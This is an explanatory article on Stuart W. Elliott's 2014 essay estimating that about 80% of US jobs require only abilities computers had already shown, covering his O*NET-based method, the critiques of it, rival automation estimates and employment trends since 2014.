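# Stuart W. Elliott's 2014 essay "Anticipating a Luddite Revival": comparing computer capabilities with the skills that jobs require

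## What is the essay, and what study came before it?

"Anticipating a Luddite Revival" is an essay about computers and employment that the economist Stuart W. Elliott published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, a US science-policy quarterly, in spring 2014. Elliott asked how many existing jobs require only abilities that computers and robots have already shown in published research, and whether the labour market could adjust as the technology spread. He concluded that about 80% of jobs require only such abilities, and that the labour market is unlikely to change as quickly as the technology.

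By then Elliott had been studying this question for close to twenty years. The OECD's profile page *Stuart Elliott* lists a BA from Columbia and a doctorate from MIT, both in economics, and postdoctoral training in cognitive psychology at Carnegie Mellon University. The Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social science, supported his early work at Carnegie Mellon with a June 1996 grant of just under $99,000, titled *Computers and the Future of Work*. As a research fellow there in 1997–98, according to the foundation's page *Stuart W. Elliott*, he studied whether commercial computers might come to replicate human work skills, whether they would compete only with less skilled workers, and how much of the labour force they would displace.

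Elliott's undated paper *Computer Technology, Human Labor, and Long-Run Economic Growth*, from the same line of work, uses growth theory to model an economy in which capital becomes able to do what labour does. It has three models. In the first, with one sector and identical workers, output grows for several decades much faster than it has historically in industrial countries, wages grow more slowly than output, and labour's share of output falls. The second adds two types of worker with fixed differences in skill, which barely changes average growth but greatly widens the wage gap between the types. The third has two sectors that need different skills, and growth over those decades is similar. The second model comes close to the 2014 essay's concern that some workers may be unable to move into the jobs that remain.

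Elliott later worked at the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, the private institutions that Congress chartered to advise on science and technology. He directed its Board on Testing and Assessment for ten years, according to the author's note to his 2017 chapter *Projecting the Impact of Information Technology on Work and Skills*, and led studies of educational tests, twenty-first-century skills and occupational certification. That post might well lead someone to think of measuring computers the way we measure students, and Elliott later did this at the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

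### The Luddites and the economists

The Luddites of the title were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. In March 1811 raiders broke into a manufacturer's shop in Arnold and wrecked the knitting frames, and night attacks soon spread across Nottinghamshire, Yorkshire and Lancashire, as DJangi (2025) recounts in *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*. The workers named themselves after Ned Ludd, a fictitious apprentice who was said to have smashed a stocking frame when his master scolded him. People now use the word for anyone who dislikes technology, which is unfair to the original Luddites, many of whom were skilled machine operators. Kevin Binfield, who edited their writings, told Smithsonian magazine in *What the Luddites Really Fought Against* that they had no objection to machines as such, but wanted them to make good cloth and to be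 run by properly apprenticed and decently paid workers.

The Luddites lost. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the last disturbance came in 1816. The number of British handloom weavers fell from 250,000 around 1800 to 7,000 about sixty years later. Yet over two centuries, the stocking frame, which the Luddites often attacked, had helped the textile industry grow and created many new jobs.

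Economists usually stress facts like that second one, and Elliott opens with their view that technological advance is central to economic growth and that the workers it displaces in one sector find work in another. The process takes time, and Elliott allows that this view may offer little reassurance in a long slump such as the one the United States had recently been through. Still, he accepts that history supports the economists, since repeated fears that machines would put a large part of the workforce permanently out of work have proved unjustified. He questions whether the pattern will hold for a technology with capabilities broad enough to extend to well-paid expert occupations such as medicine and law.

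### O*NET and its anchoring tasks

Comparing computers with the demands of a job requires a description of the job in terms of abilities. Elliott took his descriptions from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O*NET replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a catalogue that the department began in the 1930s and that covered about 12,000 occupations by 1991. Critics found the catalogue large, expensive and inflexible, and an advisory panel recommended replacing it with an electronic database. The psychologist Suzanne Tsacoumis explained the new system at a 2007 workshop, and the National Academies' *Promising New Data and Research Methods*, a chapter in the workshop summary, describes her talk. O*NET was then gathering data on 812 occupations, mostly by surveying people who do the jobs. Trained job analysts assign the ability ratings, however, because many jobholders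 find the definitions of the abilities hard to understand.

For each of 52 abilities, an occupation receives an O*NET level from 1 to 7. A bare number would mean little, so O*NET attaches anchoring tasks to the scale, as a rule at levels 2, 4 and 6. Written Comprehension, the ability to understand what one reads, is a good example. In the version that O*NET's *Level Scale Anchors* preserves from the years before 2024, the scale runs as follows:

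- O*NET level 2: understand signs on the highway.
- O*NET level 4: understand an apartment lease.
- O*NET level 6: understand an instruction book on repairing missile guidance systems.

The examples become dated, and O*NET has since reviewed 261 anchoring tasks for its ability and skill scales and rewritten 89 of them. In the current *Level Scale Anchors*, in use since October 2024, the hard manual in the example for O*NET level 6 is about repairing artificial intelligence systems.

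The scale exists to rate jobs, but its anchoring tasks also let Elliott rate computers. A reader of a computer science article can judge whether the system it describes does something more like reading a highway sign or more like reading a lease, and so place the system on the same scale as a worker.

### The 2030 study

Elliott had tried this comparison seven years before the essay, in a pilot called "Projecting the Impact of Computers on Work in 2030" (the 2030 study). He prepared it for a National Academies workshop on future skill demands, held in Washington on May 31 and June 1, 2007, according to the reference list in the workshop volume, *Research on Future Skill Demands* (2008). He chose 2030 because education would have to change if computers changed the skills people needed, and he thought schools would take at least a decade to adapt.

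The study began with the Department of Labor's occupational classification. According to a summary by SSTI, a US organisation concerned with technology and regional growth, Elliott had data for 93 of the classification's 96 groups, all but the military ones. He set aside 30 of O*NET's 52 abilities because he judged that computers already outperformed people at them. He sorted the other 22 into language, reasoning, vision and movement.

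Next he estimated the O*NET levels that computers would reach by 2030. He looked for recent articles on artificial intelligence that described active research in enough detail to compare with the anchoring tasks. He assumed that ideas under discussion in 2007 would take a decade to develop and another decade to spread. One article covered software agents that handled customer service for sales and repairs, and another was about a system that described in words how cars moved in a traffic video. From such work, he put language at level 4, reasoning at 5, and vision and movement at 3.

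The last step was to hold these four numbers against each occupation. Top executives, at 5 in language, 5 in reasoning, 4 in vision and 2 in movement, needed more than the projected computers could offer in language and vision, so Elliott projected no major impact on them. Most schoolteachers, at 4, 4, 2 and 2, were within reach on every count. Across the economy, the occupations within reach held 60% of the workforce. The workshop chapter gives the results by major group, and these are most of them:

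| Occupational group | Share of 2004 employment (%) | Share of the group displaced by 2030 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 11 | 93 |
| Office and administrative support | 17 | 90 |
| Food preparation and serving | 8 | 88 |
| Personal care and service | 3 | 81 |
| Building and grounds cleaning | 4 | 78 |
| Education, training and library | 6 | 74 |
| Transportation and material moving | 7 | 64 |
| Production | 7 | 53 |
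| Management | 6 | 41 |
| Construction and extraction | 5 | 39 |
| Protective service | 2 | 16 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 4 | 12 |
| Architecture and engineering | 2 | 11 |
| Health care practitioners | 5 | 10 |
| Science | 1 | 10 |
| Law | 1 | 6 |
| All occupations | 100 | 60 |

Sales, office work and food service held 36% of employment and account for more than half of the projected displacement. An error in how the study rated those three would therefore change the total considerably, while an error in rating lawyers would barely affect it.

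Elliott's 60% figure is the share of existing jobs whose present mix of skills computers could supply, not the share of people who would be out of work. In his account, machines would take over part of the range of skills and employment would cluster in the rest, so there might still be teachers in 2030, but they would have higher ability. He told Cech (2007), who covered the workshop in *Job Skills of the Future in Researchers' Crystal Ball*, that the country would need unprecedented investment in educating both children and adults if most workers were to stay ahead. He also warned his audience that they were "not supposed to believe any of this", because the study was only a pilot.

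The paper closed with speculation that some people might be unable to compete with computers even if they offered to work for nothing, and that within decades whole parts of the population without the necessary skills would become "essentially unemployable", in the words SSTI quotes. Later still, computers might surpass human workers altogether, and society would then have to find ways to give people income and satisfaction outside paid employment. The 2014 essay ends its argument about work with nearly the same conclusion.

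### What the first readers doubted

The education figure drew the most criticism. At the same workshop, Dixie Sommers of the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected library, training and teaching jobs to grow by 20%, or nearly two million jobs, between 2004 and 2014. The two forecasts cover different years, so both could have come true, but an audience full of educators heard that computers could replace workers in three-quarters of such jobs. Helen Ladd, an economist at Duke University, called the projection "a little absurd". She asked who would program the computers, since teachers' work differs from one classroom to the next.

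The Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, at first reacted similarly in its blog post *I for one welcome our new computer overlords*. The high figure for education and libraries seemed to undervalue tacit knowledge and the social side of work, as though teaching were only about learning facts and librarianship only about finding books. The blogger then partly withdrew the objection because repairers and protective services had low figures, and a method that underrated teachers would be unlikely to overrate repairmen.

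The study assumed that computers could reach only O*NET level 3 in vision and movement, which is probably why repairers and guards appeared less open to automation. Teaching was rated at level 2 on both, so this limit did not protect it, and the study left out whatever social demands might. Elliott acknowledged at the workshop that the pilot covered only cognitive abilities, although teachers also contribute to children's social and emotional development. He suggested that a later study could treat O*NET's social and emotional measures in the same way.

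Kenneth Spenner, a Duke sociologist who gave the formal response, criticized the method and its "absolutely heroic assumptions". The study relied on the exponential growth of processing power. Elliott had told Cech that if Moore's law (the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 months) held, computers would be able to do effectively all human work by 2100, or even 2050. Spenner answered that memory, transfer speeds, power demands and heat might slow the advance. He doubted that the articles were a fair sample of the field. He also objected that the computer ratings came from one man's "dead reckoning", and proposed that professional job analysts score the research systems as if they were scoring an occupation.

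Spenner also complained that the model assumes technology spreads smoothly and only destroys jobs. Thirty years earlier, he said, the same method would have correctly predicted that digital switching would eliminate telephone operators, but would have missed the call centres and telemarketing firms that the switches made possible. Still, he thought the approach had great promise.

David Autor, an economist, made the related point that people have an endless ability to invent activities that others will pay for. He also invoked comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. Elliott replied that he was not predicting that jobs would disappear in the near term, since firms would keep hiring people for whatever people still did better. But he thought the principle would fail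 once machines did everything better. He argued that a foreign trading partner keeps looking for ways to trade because it has wants of its own, while an economy of machines that needs no human labour would have no reason to do so. He added that new kinds of work would use the same limited set of human cognitive processes, which computers would also have by then.

Machines had already taken over much of farming and manufacturing, yet the American economy was at full employment in 2007, so the evidence at the time supported Autor. But that evidence comes from a period when people were still clearly better than machines at many things, and Elliott's claim was about what happens when they no longer are. Elliott's reply also applies to Spenner's telephone example, because new jobs help displaced workers only to the extent that the jobs require abilities machines lack, and counting new occupations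 can't show whether they do.

The session's moderator, Christopher Sager, asked for a check that might have settled more, which was to apply the method to the past and see how well it would have forecast what happened. Elliott thought this was possible for mechanical calculators and engines, but he was less sure how to find the most important cases for such a test, where a machine could have replaced a human skill and did not.

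### What changed by 2014

The essay makes the same basic comparison as the 2007 study, but without the extrapolation. Both studies draw on research articles, and the essay's list of systems again includes the customer-service agents and the traffic video. The 2007 study used the articles to project what computers would be able to do by a set year, based on rising processing power. In 2014, Elliott took the capabilities as the articles reported them and asked which jobs they already matched.

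Elliott can say something about the future only because of the diffusion lag, the time between a technique's demonstration in research and its wide use at work. Even a simple application like electronic invoicing can take decades to reach full adoption, because firms must invest and people must learn new habits. Today's research literature is therefore a rough guide to the workplace some decades from now, though Elliott says it is hard to predict when any given capability will arrive. This change in method answers Spenner's doubts about processing power, but the ratings still depend on Elliott's own reading of the articles. By that reading, about 81% of jobs are within reach of computers, compared with 60% in the 2030 study.

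## How did Elliott compare computers with jobs?

The 81% figure depends on two premises, which Elliott sets out near the start of his essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The first is that you can tell roughly which occupations a new technology will affect by comparing what it can do with what the work requires. For example, if computers can recognise speech and reason in simple ways, they can probably do some of the work of telephone operators and receptionists, and over the past few decades they have done so. The second is that research articles show new capabilities early, because of the diffusion lag. Engineers often have to refine a technique, or make it cheaper or faster, before a business can apply it.

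### The research systems

Elliott sampled articles published from 2003 to 2012 in *AI Magazine* and *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*. Both cover a wide range of research and describe systems in some detail, in a way that readers outside the field can follow. He also reasoned that the articles would describe systems near the limit of what was possible, since a system has to work well enough to give promising results and be new enough to interest an editor.

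Fifteen articles described language capabilities, 21 reasoning, 22 vision and 17 movement. The counts overlap because many systems combined several capabilities. For instance, a robot that fetched drinks and laundry on spoken command seems to appear under language, vision and movement. To guard against too much optimism, Elliott looked for each system's limits, which were usually in the range of topics or the complexity of the setting it could handle.

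The language systems spotted problematic text in insurance applications, translated car assembly instructions, and answered the tricky clues of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They could often handle the equivalent of a few written pages. In the first five years every system kept to one subject, but several later systems drew on the web and tried to deal with any subject.

Reasoning produced the most impressive results. One system matched the mean score of advanced high-school students on a chemistry exam, and others solved crosswords or dated geological landforms at an expert level. The early systems lacked common sense, since they reasoned well only within narrow specialities. In the second half of the period, Elliott found some systems that used information from the web to reason across many areas.

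The vision systems included robots that located pallets in a factory, identified types of fish, and picked out people and obstacles in a crowded museum. The movement systems kicked and passed a ball, grasped irregular objects such as lettuce, and moved chess pieces. Elliott describes no general trend in these two areas, though his examples may suggest one, since a robotic car drove in the desert in the first half of the period and in traffic in the second. He is also less specific about the limits of these systems than about the limits of the language and reasoning systems.

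### Two ratings for each job

Elliott used O*NET levels to give each occupation two ratings, one for language and reasoning and the other for vision and movement. Each rating is the occupation's highest O*NET level among the abilities in that group.

Take an invented occupation, the parcel-counter clerk, with invented levels for five abilities:

| Ability | Cluster | Invented O*NET level |
|---|---|---|
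| Written Comprehension | Language and reasoning | 4 |
| Oral Expression | Language and reasoning | 3 |
| Deductive Reasoning | Language and reasoning | 3 |
| Near Vision | Vision and movement | 3 |
| Manual Dexterity | Vision and movement | 2 |

The clerk's rating for language and reasoning is 4, the highest of 4, 3 and 3. The rating for vision and movement is 3, the higher of 3 and 2. Neither is above 4, so the job belongs to the 81%.

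If the clerk must also decide which factors should determine the insurance charge on valuable shipments, and this raises Deductive Reasoning from 3 to 5, the rating for language and reasoning becomes 5. (O*NET's example for level 5 of Deductive Reasoning was long "deciding what factors to consider in selecting stocks.") The job is then no longer in the 81%, even if the clerk still spends most of the day reading labels and handing over parcels.

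The rule is strict in that a single demanding ability takes a whole occupation off the list, however rarely the worker uses it. But it is lenient about combinations of abilities. An occupation that needs twelve abilities at level 4 gets the same rating as one that needs only one at that level, though a machine that combined all twelve would presumably be much harder to build.

Elliott added up employment by pairs of cluster ratings and found that about 81% of jobs needed nothing above level 4. This figure describes only job requirements, based on O*NET ratings and employment data. The comparison with computers also depends on Elliott's judgment that the research systems had reached about level 4 in all four capability areas.

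Elliott based that judgment on O*NET's anchoring tasks. The example for level 4 in Oral Expression is giving instructions to a lost motorist, and one system in the sample talked with people about directions. The example for level 6 in Oral Comprehension is understanding a lecture on advanced physics, which would have been too hard for a system that could handle only a few pages of text.

Sales jobs, which made up 11% of employment, needed medium levels of language and reasoning and generally little vision or movement. Jobs in construction, maintenance, production, and food and personal service made up another 30% and needed medium levels of both sets of skills. Jobs in health care, education, science, engineering and law were more likely to need skills beyond what computers could do.

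In 2014 Elliott listed education among the fields that might have to expand to take in displaced workers. This is surprising, because the 2030 study had put most schoolteachers within computers' reach, at level 4 in both language and reasoning. He does not discuss the reversal. Merging the language and reasoning ratings can't explain it, since both were 4. The underlying ratings, or his way of deriving them from O*NET, probably changed.

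Elliott repeated this kind of analysis in his 2017 handbook chapter and put the vulnerable share at 82% of current employment. The two figures are close, but the second doesn't independently confirm the first, because Elliott made the same kind of comparison both times.

### From a matching level to a whole job

Even if every rating is right, the ratings don't show that computers could do 81% of jobs, because level 4 means different things for workers and computers. A worker at level 4 has all the required abilities at once and can apply them to whatever tasks come up, while the computer rating describes a collection of separate systems, most of them built for one purpose. Someone who can understand an apartment lease can usually understand an insurance policy too, but a program that finds problems in insurance applications may be useless with a lease.

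Some of the best systems in the sample did only part of a job, even within their own speciality. The insurance system decided easy cases and gave underwriters guidance on the harder ones. Another system built rough atomic models of proteins, which experts then refined. There is good reason to expect such systems to change the work of underwriters and protein scientists, and perhaps to reduce their numbers, but these examples don't show that a machine could replace either.

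The gap is probably widest for robots. Between the 2030 study and the essay, Elliott raised his rating of computers from 3 to about 4 in vision and movement, the abilities in which others thought machines were weakest. He kept the rating for language the same and lowered the one for reasoning. So unless the job ratings account for the change, the rise from 60% to 81% must come from the higher ratings for vision and movement.

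Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University were among the doubters. Their 2013 study of automation, *The Future of Employment*, notes that robots still had trouble identifying objects in clutter and handling irregular ones. A robot that succeeded at a task in a demonstration might be unreliable when small variations arose over thousands of repetitions a day, and it might be unable to recover after dropping something. Frey and Osborne did not expect engineers to solve these problems fully within a decade or two. They too mention lettuce, which a Spanish food processor already used robots to pick up and sort. But those robots worked at a conveyor belt, which is much more orderly than a restaurant kitchen.

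The comparison also leaves out price. According to Frey and Osborne, industrial robots with machine vision and precise movement typically cost $100,000 to $150,000 at the time, and they expected the price to halve over the next decade. A cleaning job can be among the 81% and still be done by a person as long as a robot costs more.

Elliott's capability areas do not include a separate one for social skills. A few of the systems involved such skills, including a training simulation that reasoned about emotion to choose suitable language. But Elliott based his cluster ratings on O*NET's ability scales, and O*NET lists persuasion, negotiation and social perceptiveness separately, as skills. A sales job could therefore count as within computers' capabilities however much it depended on persuading people. Frey and Osborne, by contrast, treated social intelligence as one of three bottlenecks to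 automation, along with creative intelligence and the perception and handling of objects.

Elliott (2018) later argued that people tend to overrate the social skills of humans and underrate those of computers. Computers could by then recognise faces and answer direct requests. They couldn't gain the trust of an angry customer, but many people can't do that either, and he thought that nobody had yet compared the two carefully enough to settle the matter. This is a good argument against assuming that displaced workers will all find jobs that depend on social skill. It gives less support to the 2014 count, which concerns people who already have their jobs, because those whose job is to calm angry customers can presumably do it.

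Elliott names two ways the matching can go wrong. It may miss a requirement that nobody thought to list, such as the common sense a receptionist needs to answer an unexpected request, which would make the 81% too high. It may also overlook that people can redesign a task so that a machine needn't do it as a person does, which would make the 81% too low. The cotton gin, for example, removed seeds without copying the finger movements of people who did it by hand. A job that needs level 5 dexterity today may not need it after someone rearranges the work.

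Redesign of this sort was common by 2014. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could find their way around. Builders, particularly in Japan, moved part of their work into factories, where robots did not have to cope with weather and uneven ground. Both examples come from Frey and Osborne, and both weaken the objection that robots are bad at perception. One kind of error raises the estimate and the other lowers it, but there is no particular reason to think they cancel out.

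### Can O*NET's scales bear the comparison?

The job ratings also have problems. When the National Research Council reviewed O*NET in 2010, Sanchez and Autor, the economist who had questioned the 2030 study, dissented from part of the report. Sanchez and Autor (2010), in *A Database for a Changing Economy*, called the anchoring tasks "questionable and often disconcerting" and proposed that O*NET drop the level scale. Their main reason was that, across abilities and occupations, the level ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with O*NET's ratings of how important each ability is to an occupation.

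This matters more to Elliott than to most users of O*NET. A careers adviser may not mind whether a rating reflects difficulty or importance, but Elliott needs it to reflect difficulty because he wants to place computers on the same scale. If the analysts were partly recording an ability's importance to the job, then level 4 for a job does not mean quite the same thing as level 4 for a computer.

Sanchez and Autor also objected that the analysts who rate abilities work from a written description, without interviewing or observing anyone who does the job. The analysts tend to agree with each other, but they could all be wrong. Elliott therefore compares his reading of magazine articles with the analysts' reading of job descriptions, and neither requires observing the machine or the worker.

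The spacing of the anchoring tasks is also odd. For Written Expression, the example for level 4 is a job recommendation for a subordinate, and the example for level 6 is an advanced economics textbook. Much skilled writing falls between these, and an analyst has to rate most of it at level 4 or 5. When the top of a scale is so hard to reach, many jobs will be rated near the middle, and a cut-off at level 4 will include a lot of them.

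Another difficulty is that the scales order tasks by how hard they are for people. Anticipating moves in a chess game is an example of level 6 in Visualization, but computers were beating the best human players long before 2014. Knowing that a stalled car can coast downhill is an example of only level 2 in Deductive Reasoning, but computers lacked this kind of common sense. A computer may therefore perform some tasks at level 4 and fail at others at level 2, which would be strange in a person.

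This pattern, in which what is easy for people is hard for machines and the reverse, is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, built a measure around it. He rated 19,000 individual O*NET tasks rather than the abilities that an occupation needs, and scored each task on features such as how much tacit knowledge it involves and how much data exists for a machine to learn from. On this measure, management, science and engineering were the most exposed to AI, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least. Apart from management, that is nearly the reverse of Elliott's result, in which construction and maintenance were within reach of computers and science and engineering were mostly beyond it.

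Other researchers have tried to depend less on one person's reading of the literature. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* summarises one such study, in which Felten, Raj and Seamans (2019) took results from standard tests of AI systems and asked gig workers to rate how each type of AI application relates to the O*NET abilities. This method replaces Elliott's judgment with that of many people, but it still relies on O*NET to describe the jobs.

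### Why other estimates were lower

Frey and Osborne's 47% is much better known than Elliott's 81%. To calculate it, they held a workshop where machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations, the ones they were most confident about, as automatable or not. An algorithm learned how those labels related to nine O*NET variables representing the three bottlenecks, then estimated the probability of automation for more than 600 other occupations. The 47% is the share of US employment in occupations with a probability of at least 70%.

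Elliott used O*NET's levels as thresholds that computers had either reached or not, while Frey and Osborne used O*NET to find occupations that resembled those the experts had called automatable. Frey and Osborne also counted social and creative work as bottlenecks, so they could rate some jobs as safe that Elliott's two clusters would classify as vulnerable. This probably explains some of the gap between their 47% and his 81%.

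The lower figure may not be more reliable. In *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, a slide presentation from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel points out that the algorithm reproduced the experts' labels well, but nobody had checked those labels against what happens in workplaces. The occupations classed as highly automatable included roofers, models, personal care aides and animal breeders. Handel also quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who complained that the forecast implied nearly all of a million grounds and maintenance workers would be replaced, although nobody had realistically demonstrated a robot doing their work.

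Brooks's complaint applies less to Elliott, because he required a published system for each capability, though not for each job. But he had no outside check on his ratings either.

Two later studies kept Frey and Osborne's framework but looked at individual jobs instead of whole occupations, because people with the same job title often do different work. One bookkeeper may spend the day entering figures while another spends half of it advising clients, and a single rating for all bookkeepers misses that difference. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2016) accounted for this variation and found that 9% of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries, with 6% in Korea and 12% in Austria. Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) found 14% across 32 countries.

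| Study | Share within reach or at high risk (%) | What the study rated | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott (2014) | 81 | Occupations | United States |
| Elliott (2017) | 82 | Occupations | United States |
| Frey and Osborne | 47 | Occupations | United States |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini | 14 | Individual jobs | 32 countries |
| Arntz and colleagues | 9 | Individual jobs | 21 countries |

The estimated share of jobs at risk also depends on the cut-off. Nedelkoska and Quintini's 14% counts jobs with at least a 70% chance of automation. A news summary that the Center for Jobs reposted says another 32% of jobs have a chance between 50% and 70%, so a 50% cut-off would have raised the figure to 46%.

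Elliott's estimate doesn't use probabilities, but it treats everyone in an occupation alike. Rating jobs individually would remove some from the 81% of employment he counted and add others. Because the figure is already so high, it could fall further than it could rise.

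## Would most workers be displaced, and what has happened since 2014?

In his essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Elliott grants that technology could, in principle, replace workers in 80% of current jobs while the remaining 20% expanded to employ everyone. In that case, sales, management, administration, construction, maintenance and food service would shrink drastically, while health care, education, science, engineering and law would grow enormously.

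The United States has been through a change of this size before. The share of its workers in agriculture fell from about 80% in the early nineteenth century to a few percent by the late twentieth. Elliott accepts that this did not leave most people idle, but he gives three reasons why the next shift may go worse.

One difference is speed. The move out of farming took a century and a half, at about half a percentage point of the workforce a year. If computers took over 80% of jobs in thirty years, the rate would be about five times as high. A slow shift can happen between generations, as farmers' children take factory jobs and few people have to retrain in middle age. Thirty years is shorter than a working life, so more people would have to retrain partway through their careers.

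The remaining jobs would also require abilities at the higher O*NET levels, and the anchoring tasks at level 6 are hard for many people as well as for computers. Elliott finds it hard to imagine most of the labour force moving into health care, education, science, engineering and law, and he says nobody knows how far training could raise workers' skills.

His remaining reason is that computers will keep improving. He thought they might well reach O*NET level 6 too, given several more decades of research. People could then spend years qualifying for a job that computers could already do by the time they finished.

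This last reason is the most serious. More time would help with speed, and better education might help with skill. Elliott agrees with the economists that displaced workers should be able to find new positions as long as there is substantial demand for tasks that only people can perform, but of the three reasons, only continued improvement in computer capabilities threatens that demand.

Elliott concludes that the labour market is unlikely to change as quickly as the technology. At some point, which he doesn't specify, large numbers of displaced workers would be unable to do the remaining jobs, even with the time and money to retrain. The nation would then have to reconsider the role of paid employment in distributing goods and giving people's days a meaningful focus.

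### The essay and its press release

Elliott was more cautious than the publicity for his essay. He calls the study exploratory and its results "only suggestive", and he expects techniques to take several decades to spread. The journal announced in a press release of April 9, 2014, *Tech advances could eliminate the majority of current jobs*, that technology would be able to do the jobs of as many as 80% of current workers within ten to twenty years.

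The shorter period may have come from the essay's page. The subtitle refers to the next two decades, and near the end Elliott writes that researchers and policymakers must come to understand the technology "over the next decade or two", though this is the time he gives them to study the problem. By January 2015, the journal had gone back to "the next few decades" in *Technology's Workplace Impact*.

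The difference matters more now than in 2014, because the first of the press release's two decades is over. On Elliott's timescale it is still early, but someone who remembers only the release might reasonably ask why most jobs are still there. Even the release was about what machines would be able to do, though its title suggests something closer to mass layoffs.

### What history can and can't answer

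The economist Timothy Taylor replied in April 2014 with *Here Come the Robots?*, a post on his blog Conversable Economist. He wrote that automation had been under way in rich countries for about two centuries without causing a long-run rise in unemployment. The US rate had been below 6% as recently as 2004–2007. People had also worried about automation in the 1960s, enough that President Johnson signed a law in 1964 creating a national commission on it. Taylor also argued that prosperity was more likely to come from finding ways for workers of all skill levels to use robots as complements (tools that make them more productive) than from trying to stop technology from changing.

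Taylor's history only partly answers Elliott's worry about speed. The move from farms to cities was highly disruptive, as Taylor says, and employment survived it. But that move was slow, and Elliott contrasts its pace with that of the coming change.

The argument about complements is a better reply, and it addresses skill. If a robot makes a cook more productive, the cook may not need to become an engineer. But Taylor does not consider that computers keep improving, which can turn a complement into a substitute. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* gives chess and Go as examples. Teams of people and machines briefly beat either alone, until the machines improved so much that the human partner no longer helped.

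Michael Handel, who criticized Frey and Osborne's forecast, has studied how fast the skills that jobs require change. In *Job Skill Requirements* (2020), he describes earlier waves of concern about automation in the late 1920s, around 1960 and in the early 1980s. Johnson's commission concluded that slow economic growth affected unemployment far more than technology did, and the fear faded when growth picked up. Handel thinks people tend to mistake a recession for a lasting change, though he does not think these cases prove that today's concerns are unfounded.

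His figures on the pace of change are more useful here. In a 2005 survey of US workers, only 16% had needed more than a week to learn any new software in the previous three years, and only 4% had needed that long for new machinery. Slightly more than half of jobs required no more than a high school education, and half of all jobs took three and a half months or less to learn.

These numbers support Elliott's assumption of a long diffusion lag and count against the press release's figure of ten to twenty years. The evidence on skill is mixed. Nearly a third of workers with a four-year degree held jobs that required less, so some people could presumably move up if better jobs existed. But if half of all jobs need only a high school education, a very large number of people would have to move into much more skilled jobs. We can also learn little from a 2005 survey about how quickly people will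 have to adapt to the AI of the 2020s.

David Autor, who doubted the 2030 study at the 2007 workshop, has since worked with Neil Thompson on a different way of thinking about automation. They begin with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both did routine work forty years ago. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen by 39% and their employment has fallen by 32%, while inventory clerks' wages have fallen by 13% and their employment has grown by 175%.

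Autor and Thompson attribute the contrast to the kinds of tasks the software took over. It did accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic but left them the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and those who could earned more. The software also took over inventory clerks' tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left them to count and stock shelves. More people could do this work, so employment rose and pay fell. Across 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018, when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%.

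Elliott worries that displaced workers would have to move into jobs at higher O*NET levels, but automation can also lower the skill a demanding job requires, putting it within their reach. If AI could diagnose complex conditions, nurse practitioners might do work that only doctors do now. Doctors might then earn less, but Elliott's method would not show that loss because it counts the jobs computers could do and doesn't measure pay.

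New occupations can also help, though Elliott's scenario considers only the growth of existing fields. About 60% of US employment in 2018 was in specialities that did not exist in 1940. But Autor and Thompson agree with Elliott that new work often goes to different people; few factory workers who lost their jobs to machines became programmers.

### Employment since 2014

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment figures for the broad groups that Elliott discusses. The table combines its 2015 *Employment by major occupational group, 2014 and projected 2024* with the actual 2024 figures from a later *Employment by major occupational group*. All columns except the last are in millions of jobs.

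| Occupational group | 2014 | 2024 as projected in 2015 | 2024 actual | Change, 2014–24 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Elliott expected to shrink* | | | | |
| Sales | 15.4 | 16.2 | 14.5 | −6 |
| Office and administrative support | 22.8 | 23.2 | 19.3 | −15 |
| Food preparation and serving | 12.5 | 13.3 | 13.8 | +11 |
| Construction and extraction | 6.5 | 7.2 | 7.6 | +17 |
| Management | 9.2 | 9.7 | 13.6 | +49 |
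| *Elliott expected to grow* | | | | |
| Health care practitioners | 8.2 | 9.6 | 10.1 | +22 |
| Education and library | 9.2 | 9.9 | 9.8 | +6 |
| Science | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | +23 |
| Architecture and engineering | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | +5 |
| Law | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | +12 |
| All occupations | 150.5 | 160.3 | 170.0 | +13 |

Sales is the clearest case in Elliott's favour. The Bureau had expected sales employment to grow by 5%, but it shrank by 6% while total employment rose. The recorded fall in office work was even larger, but it is exaggerated because a revision of the occupational classification moved stock clerks, one of the largest private-sector occupations, into transportation. Office work and transportation together grew by 3%, far less than total employment.

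Construction and food service went the other way and beat their projections. Management grew by nearly half, though the Bureau also changed how it estimates employment, which may account for some of the increase. (Health care support, which includes aides and assistants, appears to have almost doubled, but mainly because the same revision moved personal care aides into it. Support and personal care together grew by about a fifth.)

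Ten years of employment figures can't refute a claim about what technology could do over several decades. Given the diffusion lag, Elliott would have expected much of the research he read to be still on its way into use in 2024. The figures do show how quickly employment is moving between fields. The five groups in the table that he expected to grow held 15.0% of employment in both 2014 and 2024. With computer occupations included, which grew by a third, the share rose only from 17.7% to 18.2%. By comparison, the shift out of farming averaged about five percentage points a decade. The labour market has not yet failed the test that Elliott set for it, because the change he described has hardly begun.

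More recent figures do little to change this. The Bureau counted 6.4 million construction workers, 9.1 million people in education and 9.8 million health care practitioners in its May 2025 employer survey, *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which excludes the self-employed. In *Employment Projections* (2026), it expects total employment to grow from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. Over that decade, it expects office work to lose another 752,100 jobs, sales employment to shrink by 1.4%, and the two health care groups to provide almost a third of all new jobs.

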